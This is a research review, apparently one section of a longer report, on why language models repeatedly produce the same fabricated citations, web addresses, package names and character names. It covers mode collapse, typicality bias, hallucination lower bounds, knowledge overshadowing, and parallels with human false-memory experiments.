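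*GhostCite* (Xu and colleagues), the best source on exact repeats, checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found at least one invalid citation in 604 of them. The yearly share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% up to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate for 2025, when about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained two or more likely false references. It also counts references with badly wrong author lists, which a title check would miss.

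The most repeated invalid citation in GhostCite appears in 16 papers. It refers to a real paper, which introduced AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, but gives the wrong subtitle. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site that hosts the paper's reviews, returned the wrong title, so many of the 16 groups may simply have copied the citation from there.

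"Reduction of a Game with Complete Memory to a Matrix Game" is next on the list and appears in seven papers. Game theorists have long cited a 1962 paper by the Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii under that title, so it may be a real work that the indexes lack. The other entries on the list appear in two to five papers each. None of this is good evidence that models keep inventing the same reference.

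In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of 94 researchers admitted to pasting reference data without checking it, and most relied on Google Scholar's "cite" button. The team also traced one wrong citation from a prominent paper into later papers. For the other citations, the published list gives only the title, the number of papers and the conferences, which is too little to establish the cause.

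More detail could often distinguish a copied reference from one that a model generated again. Someone who copies a reference usually copies its year, page numbers and typing errors too, but a model that generates the title again may well change the other fields, as ChatGPT did in the 2023 report. It would also help to know whether the later paper cites the earlier one and when the error first appeared. ChatGPT can't have started an error that appeared before late 2022, although it could still have helped to spread it.

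Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models on 69 passages that each had a missing reference. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was one they had already identified as a fabrication in a published paper. The models usually invented a different one. The models' titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrication, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. So for these passages, the models rarely copied the fabrication from training text or generated the same one again. The test can't rule out either one for the few false references that have already spread through many papers, since a model would have had more chances to learn those.

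An unmatched reference can also repeat because it appears in both a preprint and its journal version. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Anyone counting repeats across archives has to merge the two versions first to avoid counting the same error twice.

### Web addresses

A web address is easy to test because a program can request the page. If the request fails, though, the page may have existed once. Rao and colleagues therefore looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as hallucinated only if the archive had no copy.

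They applied this to the answers that ten AI systems with web access gave to 100 research questions. By this test, each system hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of its addresses. The highest rate came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. In OpenAI's equivalent, 10.1% of the addresses failed, but only 3.5% were hallucinated, because most of the pages that failed had once existed. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any failed address, which suggests that the models wrote those addresses without retrieving the pages.

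Rao and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, but the rates could be too high or too low. A real page that the archive never saved looks invented, which raises the rates, while an address that opens the wrong page counts as working, which lowers them. The PubMed number that led to an orthodontics paper is a similar case.

*New Study* (Law, 2025) covers a larger sample of 16 million web addresses that six AI assistants cited, collected by Ahrefs, a marketing software company. ChatGPT had the highest error rate, with 2.38% of its addresses leading to a "page not found" error, compared with 0.84% for Google Search. These figures don't distinguish invented addresses from pages that no longer exist.

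Wrong domains are more dangerous than wrong pages, because anyone can register an unused domain. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025) reports that the security company asked a model where to log in to 50 brands' websites. SC Media identifies the model as GPT-4.1. The model gave 131 hostnames, and the brands did not control 34% of them. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. The test covered only one model and 50 brands, and Netcraft sells protection against phishing.

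There is little evidence on whether models repeat the same false addresses. The three counts above measure how often addresses are wrong, but not how often the same wrong address recurs. The one clear measurement concerns code repositories, the online folders that hold a project's files. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that some models gave a single invented address for the same repository in over 90% of runs, while others gave widely varying answers. Repository addresses are short and follow a fixed pattern, so they may behave more like package names than like citations. Assuming the same of login pages or news articles would be risky until someone reruns those questions too.

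## Why invented people keep getting the same names

Fictional people are a useful comparison with packages and citations. When a user asks for a made-up scientist, the model has no correct name to recall and no reason to abstain, so we only need to explain why it picks one name when thousands would do. Models are very repetitive here too. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to invent an expert, it chose Aris Thorne 93% of the time.

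That figure comes from *The Ghost Couple* (2026), in which Brzozowski and Chung tested nine versions of Claude, one Gemini model and at least ten versions of GPT (ten in the text, eleven in the appendix). They wrote 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert, 30 for two and 30 for three, although not every model received every set. All runs used a temperature of 1.

The most common name differed by model family. Claude's was Elena Vasquez, who appeared in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers about a single expert. (The text also gives 73%, which doesn't match the tables.) GPT's was Elara Voss, with a peak of 23%. Some names also tended to appear together when the prompt asked for two people. Gemini paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23%. Elara Voss was not regularly paired with any one name.

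### The pair and the decline

Brzozowski and Chung go further and claim that the paired names appear together far more often than chance would predict, and that Anthropic, Claude's developer, actively suppressed them in later versions. The counts below are out of 30 answers each and come from their percentages. The versions are in order of release.

| Claude version | Vasquez, one person requested | Vasquez, two requested | Chen, two requested | Both names |
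|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If Claude Sonnet 4 chose the two names independently, both would appear in about 30 × (18/30) × (9/30) = 5.4 answers. They appeared together in 7, a difference that could easily be luck. Across all nine versions combined, they appeared together in 26 answers, roughly twice the 13 or so expected by chance, so the names do seem to be linked. Some of that link could still come from the prompts. If both names are common in thriller scenes and rare in grant proposals, they will appear together more often than expected even if neither makes the other more likely.

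The decline is real but not monotonic, although it is described that way in the text. The single-person count for Elena Vasquez falls from 20 to 2, then rises to 9. The count for the pair falls more steadily, reaching zero in Sonnet 4.6, but with only 30 answers, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

This decline suggests deliberate suppression, but Brzozowski and Chung have no direct evidence of it. Training a new version could change a model's most common name without anyone intending it. The choice of prompts also matters, since a name that seems to have disappeared for one role can evidently still appear every time for another. Brzozowski and Chung cite a blogger, Jochen Voss, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a software developer 100 times and got Marcus Chen every time. In their own single-expert prompts, which mostly asked for scientists and scholars, the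 same model never used that name.

Even a ban on the most common names might only have moved the repetition to other names. In the largest test of this, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models. On average, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. The researchers then told each model to avoid its 20 most frequent names. The chance of a match fell to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining matches came from names that had newly become common, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma. The names also became more unusual. In English, the share of characters whose first names appear in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

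### From fiction to false records

An invented name becomes part of a false claim when someone presents the character as a real person. A short story doesn't do that, so the names in it aren't fabricated identifiers. Brzozowski and Chung found many cases of such false claims on Zenodo, CERN's research repository, which issues a DOI for each upload.

They searched Zenodo for two journal titles that have no entry in Crossref and found 1,655 records with Zenodo DOIs. The records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but timestamps at DataCite, the agency that registers the DOIs, place 99% of the registrations in March and April 2026. The mismatch alone would prove little, since researchers often upload old papers. It is much more suspicious alongside journals with no publisher record and uploads at about 25 a day for two months. (The monthly counts, 991 and 666, add up to two more than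 the reported total, so the data contain at least a small error.)

Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, just ahead of Liam Chen with 74. Brzozowski and Chung stress that they didn't search for her name, but they took the two journal titles from an earlier collection of records that they built by searching for names like hers, so her presence is less surprising than it sounds. None of the other most frequent authors was a favourite in their tests of the models. A language model probably supplied at least some of the names, but the records don't show which model, or whether anyone asked it for fictional authors.

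Whoever uploaded the records turned the names into false claims. The DOIs lead to real Zenodo pages, so a check that only tests whether a DOI works would pass them all. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records.

The same names also spread on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. The number of pages combining two of the surnames the models produce most often rose sharply from December 2025, while the number with comparable surnames stayed flat. Brzozowski and Chung suggest using the date of such a rise to work out when a model was in use. That seems doubtful, because surnames from all three model families became more common in the same month, regardless of when the models were released.

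### How a mild preference becomes near-certainty

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this kind of narrowing, in which a model repeatedly gives a few answers where many would do. Many of them trace it to the training on examples and ratings that follows pretraining. A model that has not yet had this later training is called a base model. Preference tuning, the stage that uses ratings, makes the answers that raters prefer more probable.

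Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters themselves contribute to mode collapse because people tend to prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term that later cancels, they write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) + *α* log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *u* is the answer's true quality, *p* is its probability under the base model, and *α* is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Preference tuning looks for a new distribution, *q*, that earns a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A constant, *β*, sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each base probability by exp(*r*/*β*). Since exp(*α* log *p* / *β*) is just *p* raised to the power *α*/*β*, this gives

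*q*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*)ᵞ exp(*u*(*x*, *y*)/*β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and only the power *γ* matters. Names for a fictional scientist are a good example. For package names, the quality term should be higher for a real name, but only if raters check that the package exists.

Suppose that a base model gives one name 30% of the time and seven others 10% each, and that raters like them all equally. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, *γ* is 6, and the tuned model gives the first name with probability

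0.3⁶ / (0.3⁶ + 7 × 0.1⁶) = 729/736 ≈ 99%

The chance of getting that name in all ten of ten runs would be about 0.0006% for the base model and about 91% for the tuned model. With a weaker preference, where *α* equals *β* and so *γ* is 2, the first name's probability rises only to 56%.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and computed how probable each answer was under two base models. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. The estimates of *α* were 0.57 and 0.65.

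Those estimates can't go directly into the formula because they use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The implied effect on a long answer would therefore be much weaker. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity. If the base models assign clear prose a higher probability, a preference for clarity may explain some of the apparent preference for familiar text.

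### Names that are rare in the training text

The formula can only strengthen a preference that the base model already has, so when all the names are equally good, the tuned model's favourite must also be the base model's favourite. Such a name was presumably common in the training text, and there is some evidence of this for Gemini. Brzozowski and Chung cite another blogger, Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in a public collection of science-fiction book descriptions.

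For other names, simple frequency is a poor explanation. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from different developers write 20,000 stories from bare requests such as "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in a collection of recent novels.

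One of the four models was from the OLMo 3 family, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. In the fiction that Hamilton and Mimno identified in that data, Elias appeared 4.0 times per million words in the pretraining text and 52.7 times per million in the later training material. Elara rose from 1.2 to 108. Even in the later material, both names are far rarer than in the stories the models write.

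An overall count may understate how much a model could learn from that material. About three-quarters of the later stories came from conversations with chatbot users, and many were fan fiction, in which the characters already have names. The more relevant figure for a bare request is how often Elias appears when the writer has to make up a name, which Hamilton and Mimno did not measure separately. They found that 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contained at least one of 11 stock words, such as "Elias" or "lighthouse". The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage.

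Nobody has retrained the model without those 3,053 stories to see whether the name Elias disappears, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues go too far when they describe this as tracing the pattern to them.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining text, so any difference between them must come from later training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared the two on random choices. They asked models to pick options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and measured how far the actual choices were from the target on a scale from 0 to 1.

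Tuning widened the average gap in all three model families, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo 2, it grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final model. Further pretraining on code didn't have this effect on Qwen. The researchers could also control the effect by adding only part of the change tuning had made to a model's weights. The more they added, the more the model favoured one answer.

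Typicality bias alone does not easily explain the Mistral result, because that model's public description mentions training on example answers but not on raters' preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that training on example answers also reduced diversity in OLMo 3. They measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varied across 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories. One version, tuned on example answers from two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage and only another 4% in preference tuning. A second version, tuned on examples from more sources, lost 38% at the first stage and 23% at the second. Versions trained only on automatic rewards kept 93%.

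Preference tuning can narrow a model's output, but copying a few other models can narrow it before any rater is involved. The two explanations may overlap, because raters' preferences may have helped narrow the copied models' output.

Copying could also help explain why different companies' models sometimes agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but they couldn't check because the companies keep their training data private.

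Random pairs are a poor baseline because answers to the same request naturally resemble each other, and Jiang and colleagues describe them as only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked instead at answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 between two models is unremarkable. Some of the effect remained, though, because similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas.

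Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many other images each appeared much less often. Models from different companies agree less on invented names. Elias, Mara and Elara turn up in stories from several developers' models, but the most common invented expert was different in each of the three model families that Brzozowski and Chung tested.

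None of these studies compares base and tuned models on invented names. OLMo 3 would make the comparison fairly easy because its developer has released the model from every stage of training. Base models often don't follow requests, so researchers could give each version the same opening of a story, cut off just before the first name, and record the probability of each candidate name. If frequency in the pretraining text is enough to explain the repeated names, Elias should be about as probable in the base model as in the tuned one.

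Typicality bias should raise the odds between any two equally good names to the same power, *γ*. With *γ* = 6, a name that was three times as likely as another would become 729 times as likely. If Elias instead starts well behind other names and overtakes them during tuning, the tuning data must have favoured it in some other way. Retraining without the 3,053 stories would show whether they were responsible. The same method would work for package names, using text that breaks off after `pip install`.

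## How next-word prediction produces a predictable wrong name

Naming conventions are one likely source of a model's preference for a particular name. The model learns these conventions from thousands of real names and can combine them into a name that nobody has registered. Later training can strengthen the preference.

### Building a name from its parts

Suppose that a user asks for a Python package that reads [format], a file type from a company called [vendor], and that no such package exists. Many real packages begin with a company or product, go on to a format and end with a word for what the package does. A model that has learned this pattern might open with `[vendor]` with a probability of 0.5, `py` with 0.3 and `[format]` with 0.2. After `[vendor]`, it continues with `-[format]` with a probability of 0.9. It then chooses between `-reader` (0.6) and `-parser` (0.4). The probability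 of the full name `[vendor]-[format]-reader` is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27

In ten runs, the chance of never seeing this name is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%, and the chance of seeing it exactly once is 10 × 0.27 × 0.73⁹, or about 16%. The chance of seeing it at least twice is therefore about 80%, even though it was never in the training text and two of the three choices were far from certain. The version ending in `-parser` has a probability of 0.18, so the two names together make up 45% of the answers.

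Changing the temperature to *T* has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model therefore squares the probabilities, and the chance of `-reader` becomes

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36/0.52 ≈ 0.69

while `-parser` falls to 0.31. The first choice rises from 0.5 to 0.66 and the second from 0.9 to 0.99 (if a single alternative holds the other 0.1). The full name now has a probability of 0.45 and appears at least twice in ten runs about 98% of the time.

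Because temperature acts on each choice separately, it can also change which name is most common. If the model chose `py` first with a probability of 0.3, and then completed it the same way with a probability of 0.95, the resulting name would have a probability of 0.285. At a temperature of 1, that name would appear slightly more often than `[vendor]-[format]-reader`. Near zero, the model would always start with `[vendor]`, so the `py` name would never appear. A test at a temperature of zero can therefore miss the name that users see most often.

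Generating a name one token at a time doesn't by itself make a wrong name probable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) points out that any set of probabilities for whole texts can be rewritten as next-token probabilities, so a model that picked complete names in one step could produce the same wrong names with the same probabilities. A model that has written `[vendor]-[format]` may still have no real name left to finish, and limits on computation may make some openings hard to finish correctly.

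### Why some errors are expected

Kalai and Vempala also prove that, for certain facts, a model that predicts text well must make things up at a certain rate. They have in mind facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Their result applies to calibrated models. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often on average. With a probability of at least 99%,

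hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once, *C* measures how far the model is from calibration, *F* and *H* are the numbers of true and false statements of this kind, and *n* is the number of training documents.

The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model therefore has to give statements it has never seen a total probability about equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. It can't distinguish the true statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

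The proof assumes that the training documents are independent, that each contains at most one such fact, and that every fact is true. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that the model writes without a prompt.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take a more general route, which compares writing valid text with recognising it. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in training, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model serves as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Then

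error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid texts and *δ* is the gap between the total probability of the accepted texts under the model and in the training distribution.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/*E*, so the model must write accepted errors at least 10% of the time. If *δ* is close to zero, the model also gives about 10% of its probability to texts it rejects. At most *V*/*E* of that can go to valid texts, because there are *V* of them and each rejected one has a probability of 1/*E* or less. The rest goes to rejected errors. The model has therefore misjudged 10% of the test, and its error rate when writing is at least 20% minus *V*/*E* and *δ*.

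Pretraining tends to keep the gap *δ* small, because if it were large, the model could fit its training text better by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down together.

The 2025 paper then applies this result to questions, and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

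where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the training data, and *W* is the number of wrong answers to each question. For a calibrated model with 100 million examples, *s* = 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, this gives

0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 18.0%

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method would err at most 20.1% of the time in this example, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to 7.7%. The 2024 formula is not useful for birthdays because its third term alone is 300/364, or 82%.

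Both results describe base models. Later training can reduce errors by giving up calibration, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests reward guessing over abstaining.

### What the bounds leave out

The argument about facts seen once does not apply well to identifiers. Kalai and Vempala themselves see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. Most packages probably also appear in several places, such as a registry page, a code repository and often some documentation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles.

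Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers for accuracy and relevance. Among 16 models of known size, a curve based only on the number of parameters and the amount of literature on the topic explained 60% of the variation in scores. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works in the index they used. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion version. The study is correlational, and larger models may also have had better training data.

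None of this determines which wrong answer a model gives. A model that always answers 1 January when it doesn't know a birthday can have the same error rate as one that spreads its guesses over the whole year. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. This is roughly what we would expect in the theory's ideal setting. If the facts have no pattern, no wrong date is better than another, and two evenly spread guesses match only about once in 365 tries.

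A package name that keeps coming back is therefore evidence of a pattern that the bounds leave out.

### Shared text and naming rules

Wrong names in the training text can produce such a pattern. Churilov gives this as one of two explanations for the 104 names that all five of his models fabricated.

But models can also agree when they have nothing to copy. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote a multiple-choice question about a concept it had made up, and a model in a fresh session answered it. The answers matched the intended option more often than the 25% expected by chance, and most often when both models came from the same family. Some of this agreement could come from the wording, since the model writing the question may make the intended answer sound better than the others, but even then both models must be responding to the same clues.

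Naming conventions could produce the same kind of agreement for packages. Churilov's example is `@ember/service`, one of four Ember modules among the JavaScript names that all five models fabricated. Most JavaScript names beginning with @ and an organisation's name are separate packages, so a model that follows the convention will try to install this module as if it were one. The four modules account for 148 of the 209 mentions of these fabricated names, although some of those mentions may be correct imports.

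Churilov also suggests that naming conventions explain why all five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript. Python names mix hyphens, underscores and dots, and a package often has a different name from its module, so a model has more ways to combine the right words incorrectly. That could plausibly raise the error rate, but it should also spread the errors over more names. The same wrong name will keep recurring only if one convention is clearly stronger than the others.

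### When a frequent fact displaces a rare one

A model may also answer a similar but much more common question instead of the one it was asked. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this knowledge overshadowing and reports that it happens even when all the training text is true.

A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes asking DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named Kaplan, who co-wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws.

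To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Two groups of sequences had most of their tokens in common, but each group had its own distinctive part and its own ending. One group appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of a rare sequence and measured how often it produced the common ending. They divided this by how often the model produced that ending where it was correct. The resulting rate, *R*, followed

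*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀)

where *P* is how many times more common the frequent group is, and *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. *R* also rose with the logarithm of two other quantities, the number of parameters and the relative length. Relative length is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one of seven, so the relative length is 7. (One model answered Kim Jong Un.)

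Under this law, raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 increases the rate by as much as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The law can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and the share of wrong answers can't exceed 100%.

Zhang and colleagues used the curves from the random sequences to predict errors in models fine-tuned on artificial facts written in ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, so a true rate of 50% would be predicted as about 46% or 54%. However, the artificial facts had the same controlled structure as the random sequences. In ordinary training text, nobody can count the competing facts precisely enough to apply the law.

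The effect of model size is the most uncertain part. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, whereas Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall references better. Both results may hold, because the artificial dataset had only about 20 million tokens. Even the small models could probably store all of it, so extra capacity made little difference. With real training text, the extra capacity may matter more than any increase in overshadowing. The size comparison also mixed several model families, which differ in more than size.

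Overshadowing produces a fabricated identifier when the model combines parts of two things, as when a citation credits Kaplan with someone else's paper. Similarly, if a little-known tool's package has an unusual ending, the model might replace it with the ending that better-known tools use. For packages, though, overshadowing would often produce a real package that is wrong for the task, which isn't a fabrication.

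### Falling back on a constant guess

The last cause applies to requests unlike anything in the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer, which is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. If 30% of the training examples were cats and 70% were dogs, a network shown a very unfamiliar input would give probabilities of about 30% for cat and 70% for dog.

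Kang and colleagues traced this to the network's later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals there, so the output depended more on the constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input. When the researchers calculated the output from these constants alone, it was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

The researchers saw the drift in eight datasets, but only one contained text, and the network trained on it classified Amazon reviews rather than generating text. In some cases, the output moved away from the constant guess instead. This happened with images of digits that the researchers had altered to fool the network, and with one type of noise in photos of faces, perhaps because a network trained to estimate age treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

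*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of a language model that differed only in how they handled the unfamiliar examples in the training data. When asked new unfamiliar questions, the versions trained on answers to those examples reproduced the mix of answers they had seen for them. Since nothing else differed between the versions, the examples must have determined that mix.

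The small models that Smith and colleagues tested may show something similar. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics, so it looks like a constant guess. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine references on political science were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. This fits overshadowing better, since a famous work seems to have displaced the others in its field.

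A constant guess is a fixed set of probabilities and needn't favour one name strongly. If the best blind guess gives a certain ending a probability of 5%, a model that relies on that guess entirely will still use the ending only 5% of the time at a temperature of 1. Smith and colleagues ran the models in their main analysis at a temperature of zero, so their results probably overstate how often users would see the same surname. At ordinary temperatures, a constant guess can explain why one name recurs so often only if the guess already favoured that name strongly or mode collapse has made it do so.

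### Telling the causes apart

Someone who has found a recurring name can test these causes by changing the prompt and measuring how the name's probability changes. With an open model, they can read the probability directly. With other models, they can estimate it from repeated runs, but ten runs are too few. Even in 100 runs, a name with a true probability of 27% will usually appear anywhere from 18 to 36 times.

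| Cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Search older text for the name, then swap the product for a made-up one | The exact name appears in the older text, and the made-up product doesn't get a matching name |
| Naming rule | Swap the product for a made-up one | The model builds the same kind of name around the new product |
| Overshadowing | Remove the detail that sets the request apart, then describe it at greater length | Removing it changes little, and a longer description makes the error rarer |
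| Constant guess | Ask about unrelated and equally obscure subjects | The same name, or the same part of it, keeps appearing |

The overshadowing test can give a number. Zhang and colleagues compare the probability of each token with and without part of the prompt, and the same comparison works for a whole name:

log [*p*(name | full prompt) / *p*(name | prompt without the detail)]

If the probability is 0.27 with the detail and 0.25 without it, the result is about 0.08, so the detail barely affects the answer. If the probability without it is 0.01, the result is 3.3 and the model is clearly using the detail. Zhang and colleagues also used this comparison to correct answers, by lowering the scores of tokens that were just as probable without the detail. On one artificial test, this raised Mistral 7B's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. A result near zero could also mean that the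 model gives the same guess for every subject, so the next step is to change the subject entirely and check that the answer changes too, as an overshadowed answer should.

The effects of shared text and naming rules are harder to separate, because people follow the same conventions and make the same mistakes. For `pip install huggingface-cli`, one test is to describe a made-up company whose command is `[company]-cli` and ask the model how to install it. If the model answers `pip install [company]-cli` about as often as it makes the original mistake, the naming rule is enough to explain the error. If it makes the mistake much more often for Hugging Face, it has probably learned something specific to that company, either from a page with the wrong install command or from often seeing "Hugging Face" and `huggingface-cli` together.

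## Associative lures in human memory

The associative-lure account compares a model's fabricated names with a mistake people make when recalling lists of words. In 1894, the psychologist E. A. Kirkpatrick described reading ten common words, such as "spool", "thimble" and "knife", to his students. When he later asked what they had heard, many of them added "thread", "needle" and "fork".

The mistake becomes much more common when many words on a list are associated with the same missing word, called the lure. Psychologists' standard method for producing the mistake is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure.

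### The word-list procedure

The researcher starts with a word such as "sleep" and looks up the words people most often associate with it. Usually 15 of these words, such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, make up the list. Participants hear the list, which doesn't contain "sleep", and then write down every word they remember.

In 1959, James Deese tested recall with lists of words associated with a missing word, but few psychologists followed up his work until Roediger and McDermott's *Creating False Memories* (1995). In the first of its two experiments, 36 students heard six 12-word lists, chosen because they had produced the most errors for Deese. Although the instructions warned them not to guess, the students wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. They wrote down any other wrong word for only 14% of the lists,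 so most of their errors were the predictable one of recalling the missing word.

The students then rated words on a four-point scale from "sure new" to "sure old". They rated 84% of the lures as old, compared with 86% of the words they had heard and 2% of unrelated words. They chose "sure old" for 58% of the lures and 75% of the words they had heard.

The effect was no weaker in the second experiment, which used 24 lists of 15 words rather than six hand-picked lists that might have exaggerated it. Thirty students each heard 16 of the lists and falsely recalled 55% of the lures for the lists they had to write down from memory. In a later recognition test on those lists, they accepted 81% of the lures and 79% of the real words. They said they could remember the moment of hearing 58% of the lures and 57% of the real words, rather than just knowing that the word had been on the list.

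Writing the lures down probably strengthened the false memories. When students did arithmetic after a list instead of recalling it, they accepted fewer of its lures (72%), though still far more than the 16% for lists they had never heard. False memories can also include invented details. In later experiments with two speakers, participants were willing to say which speaker had read out the lure, though neither had.

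### Why some lists work better than others

Researchers build all these lists in the same way, but some produce false memories far more often than others. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 of them in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of participants recalled the missing word after studying the lists for "window", "sleep", "smell" and "doctor", compared with only 10% for the "king" list.

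Deese had found a good predictor of these differences, which psychologists now call backward associative strength. It measures how readily the words on a list evoke the missing one:

BAS = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *P*(lure | wordᵢ)

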